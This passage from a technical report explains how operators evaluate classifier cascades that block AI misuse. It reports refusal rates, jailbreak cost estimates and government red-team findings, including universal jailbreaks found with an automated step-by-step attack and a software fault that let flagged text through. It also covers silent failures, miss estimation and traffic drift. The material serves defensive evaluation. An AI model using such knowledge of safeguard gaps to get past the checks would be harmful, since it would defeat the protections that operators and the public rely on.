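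Sharma and colleagues also applied the same improved method to a constitution with that wider scope and measured a refusal rate of about 1.74% on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older pair refused 0.073%. The drop to 0.050% is a reduction of 97%, 87% or 32%, depending on the starting point. The 32% figure is the fairest because the same team measured comparable systems, though not at the same time or on the same generator.

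An independent group can avoid some of these problems by attacking several products under identical conditions. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested four models this way and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the group found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These estimates apply to the whole product, including its refusal training, so they can't show how much the cascade contributes.

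### What government testers found

Government institutes can test with access that bounty participants don't get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US and UK institutes early versions of its classifiers, models without safeguards, and live classifier scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single gap. An automated system produced another by improving a weaker attack step by step.

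OpenAI turned off account bans while the UK AI Security Institute tested its safeguards. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and raised many flags.

Turning off account bans during testing lets testers find weaknesses faster, but their success rate no longer resembles an ordinary attacker's. An operator can partly correct for this by counting the flags each tester raised before the first success. If a tester raised 200 flags and the operator normally closes accounts after ten, a real attacker working the same way would have needed about 20 accounts.

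Both accounts come from the companies whose products the institutes tested, though neither makes the products look unbreakable. The UK institute's own results are similar. Computer Weekly reported that the institute found a way past every system it tested, but that the time its team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations.

### Staged release and silent faults

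In a staged release, the operator first enforces the cascade's verdicts for a small share of accounts. In the example service, 1% of accounts would produce about 100,000 exchanges and 50 flags a day. Distinguishing a flag rate of 0.050% from one of 0.036% takes about 340,000 exchanges in each group, or three and a half days. The operator now learns how often users rephrase, complain or leave, but almost nothing about misses, because 1% of this traffic contains about one harmful exchange a day.

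Staged release also tests the software around the checker, which can have faults that measuring the checker's accuracy would not reveal. In the first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the text correctly, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through. The UK institute found configurations of OpenAI's products in which harmful content could pass without triggering moderation.

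A checker can also fail to return a verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports no result for one of its second checkers because the run had recorded failed calls instead of scores. If a live system treats a failed call as a pass, content gets through unchecked and nobody notices. Kramár and colleagues had a related problem when their automated attack search started to crash the servers, because their test counted a missing response as a success. An operator should decide in advance what happens when a verdict is missing, and count how often that happens.

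Operators can detect a total failure quickly because flags drop suddenly. The example service gets about 3.5 flags a minute, so if flags are independent, a given two-minute period has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing without one. A fault on a single route that carries 1% of traffic is much harder to see, because it removes about 51 flags a day from a total that varies by about 70 from day to day by chance. Operators can find such faults by regularly sending known harmful test prompts through every route and checking that the system stops each answer.

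### Estimating misses in traffic that nobody reads

False alarms are easy to count because each one leaves a flag that somebody can review, but misses are mixed in with the exchanges that the cascade has cleared. The example service has 150 misses a month among about 300 million cleared exchanges, so a random sample of 60,000 cleared exchanges would contain 0.03 misses on average.

Sampling by score makes reviewers more likely to find misses. Suppose that 120 of the 150 misses are among the 300,000 highest-scoring cleared exchanges, and that reviewers split their 60,000 readings equally between this group and the rest.

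| Cleared exchanges | Number in a month | Read | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 300,000 | 30,000 | 12 | 120 |
| All others | 299.5 million | 30,000 | 0 | 0 to 30,000 |

Each harmful exchange found in the first group represents ten, which gives the estimate of 120. None were found in the second group, but its rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or about 30,000 misses. The cascade caught 2,850 harmful exchanges that month, so its recall could be anywhere from 9% to 96%. Sampling by score gives a good estimate of narrow misses but provides very little information about attacks that the checker confidently scored as harmless.

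A stronger model can review far more exchanges than people can. If it reviewed three million from the second group and found no attacks, the upper limit on misses would fall from 30,000 to 300, and recall would be at least 87%. This assumes the model recognises every attack, so the operator also has to measure how often it misses the same attacks as the cascade. Choosing some exchanges by other signals, such as earlier flags on the account, helps find attacks that every score missed.

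People outside the company discover some misses. In 2025 Anthropic was paying a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. These sources can't provide a miss rate, but they can reveal an attack that no sample would have caught.

### When the traffic changes

Test results go out of date even if the cascade doesn't change. After the nuclear classifier raised no false alarms on its synthetic test, Anthropic ran it on a share of live traffic. Events in the Middle East then led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. A later step that reviewed flagged conversations in groups identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Unannounced tests like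 this are a good check that the whole pipeline works.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a way to notice such changes without human labels. An added layer estimates whether each of the checker's verdicts is correct under the operator's own policy, and the operator watches those estimates for drift. Reviewers still have to read some exchanges to find out what went wrong. Rerunning the original test sets helps with this, because different results mean something in the software has changed, while unchanged results mean the traffic probably has.

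Appeals provide another sample, but only of false alarms, because attackers have no reason to report a miss. A rise in appeals from one profession can be an early sign that the cascade is wrongly blocking its members' requests.

### What a published claim should include

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for such assessments, and UK AISI also offers developers a template of questions to answer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks and separate results for each major way of deploying a model, because the same model can come with different safeguards. For a cascade, a reader needs at least these figures:

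- the date of each test, the generator, the version of the cascade and the product it protected
- the flag rate and escalation rate on live traffic, with the number of exchanges and whether the rate is per exchange, conversation or session
- the false-alarm rate for ordinary and borderline exchanges separately, broken down by field, with the number that people reviewed
- recall for each kind of attack and each condition, such as prompt length and language, at the same thresholds that produced the false-alarm rate
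- the share of the generator's own harmful answers that the whole cascade missed
- the number of red-teamers, hours, queries and successes, with the definition of success, the testers' access and the flags they raised before succeeding
- the amount of text that users saw before the system stopped an answer, and the share of exchanges that never received a verdict
- the added delay and computing cost
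- a 95% interval for every rate, and the original counts behind it
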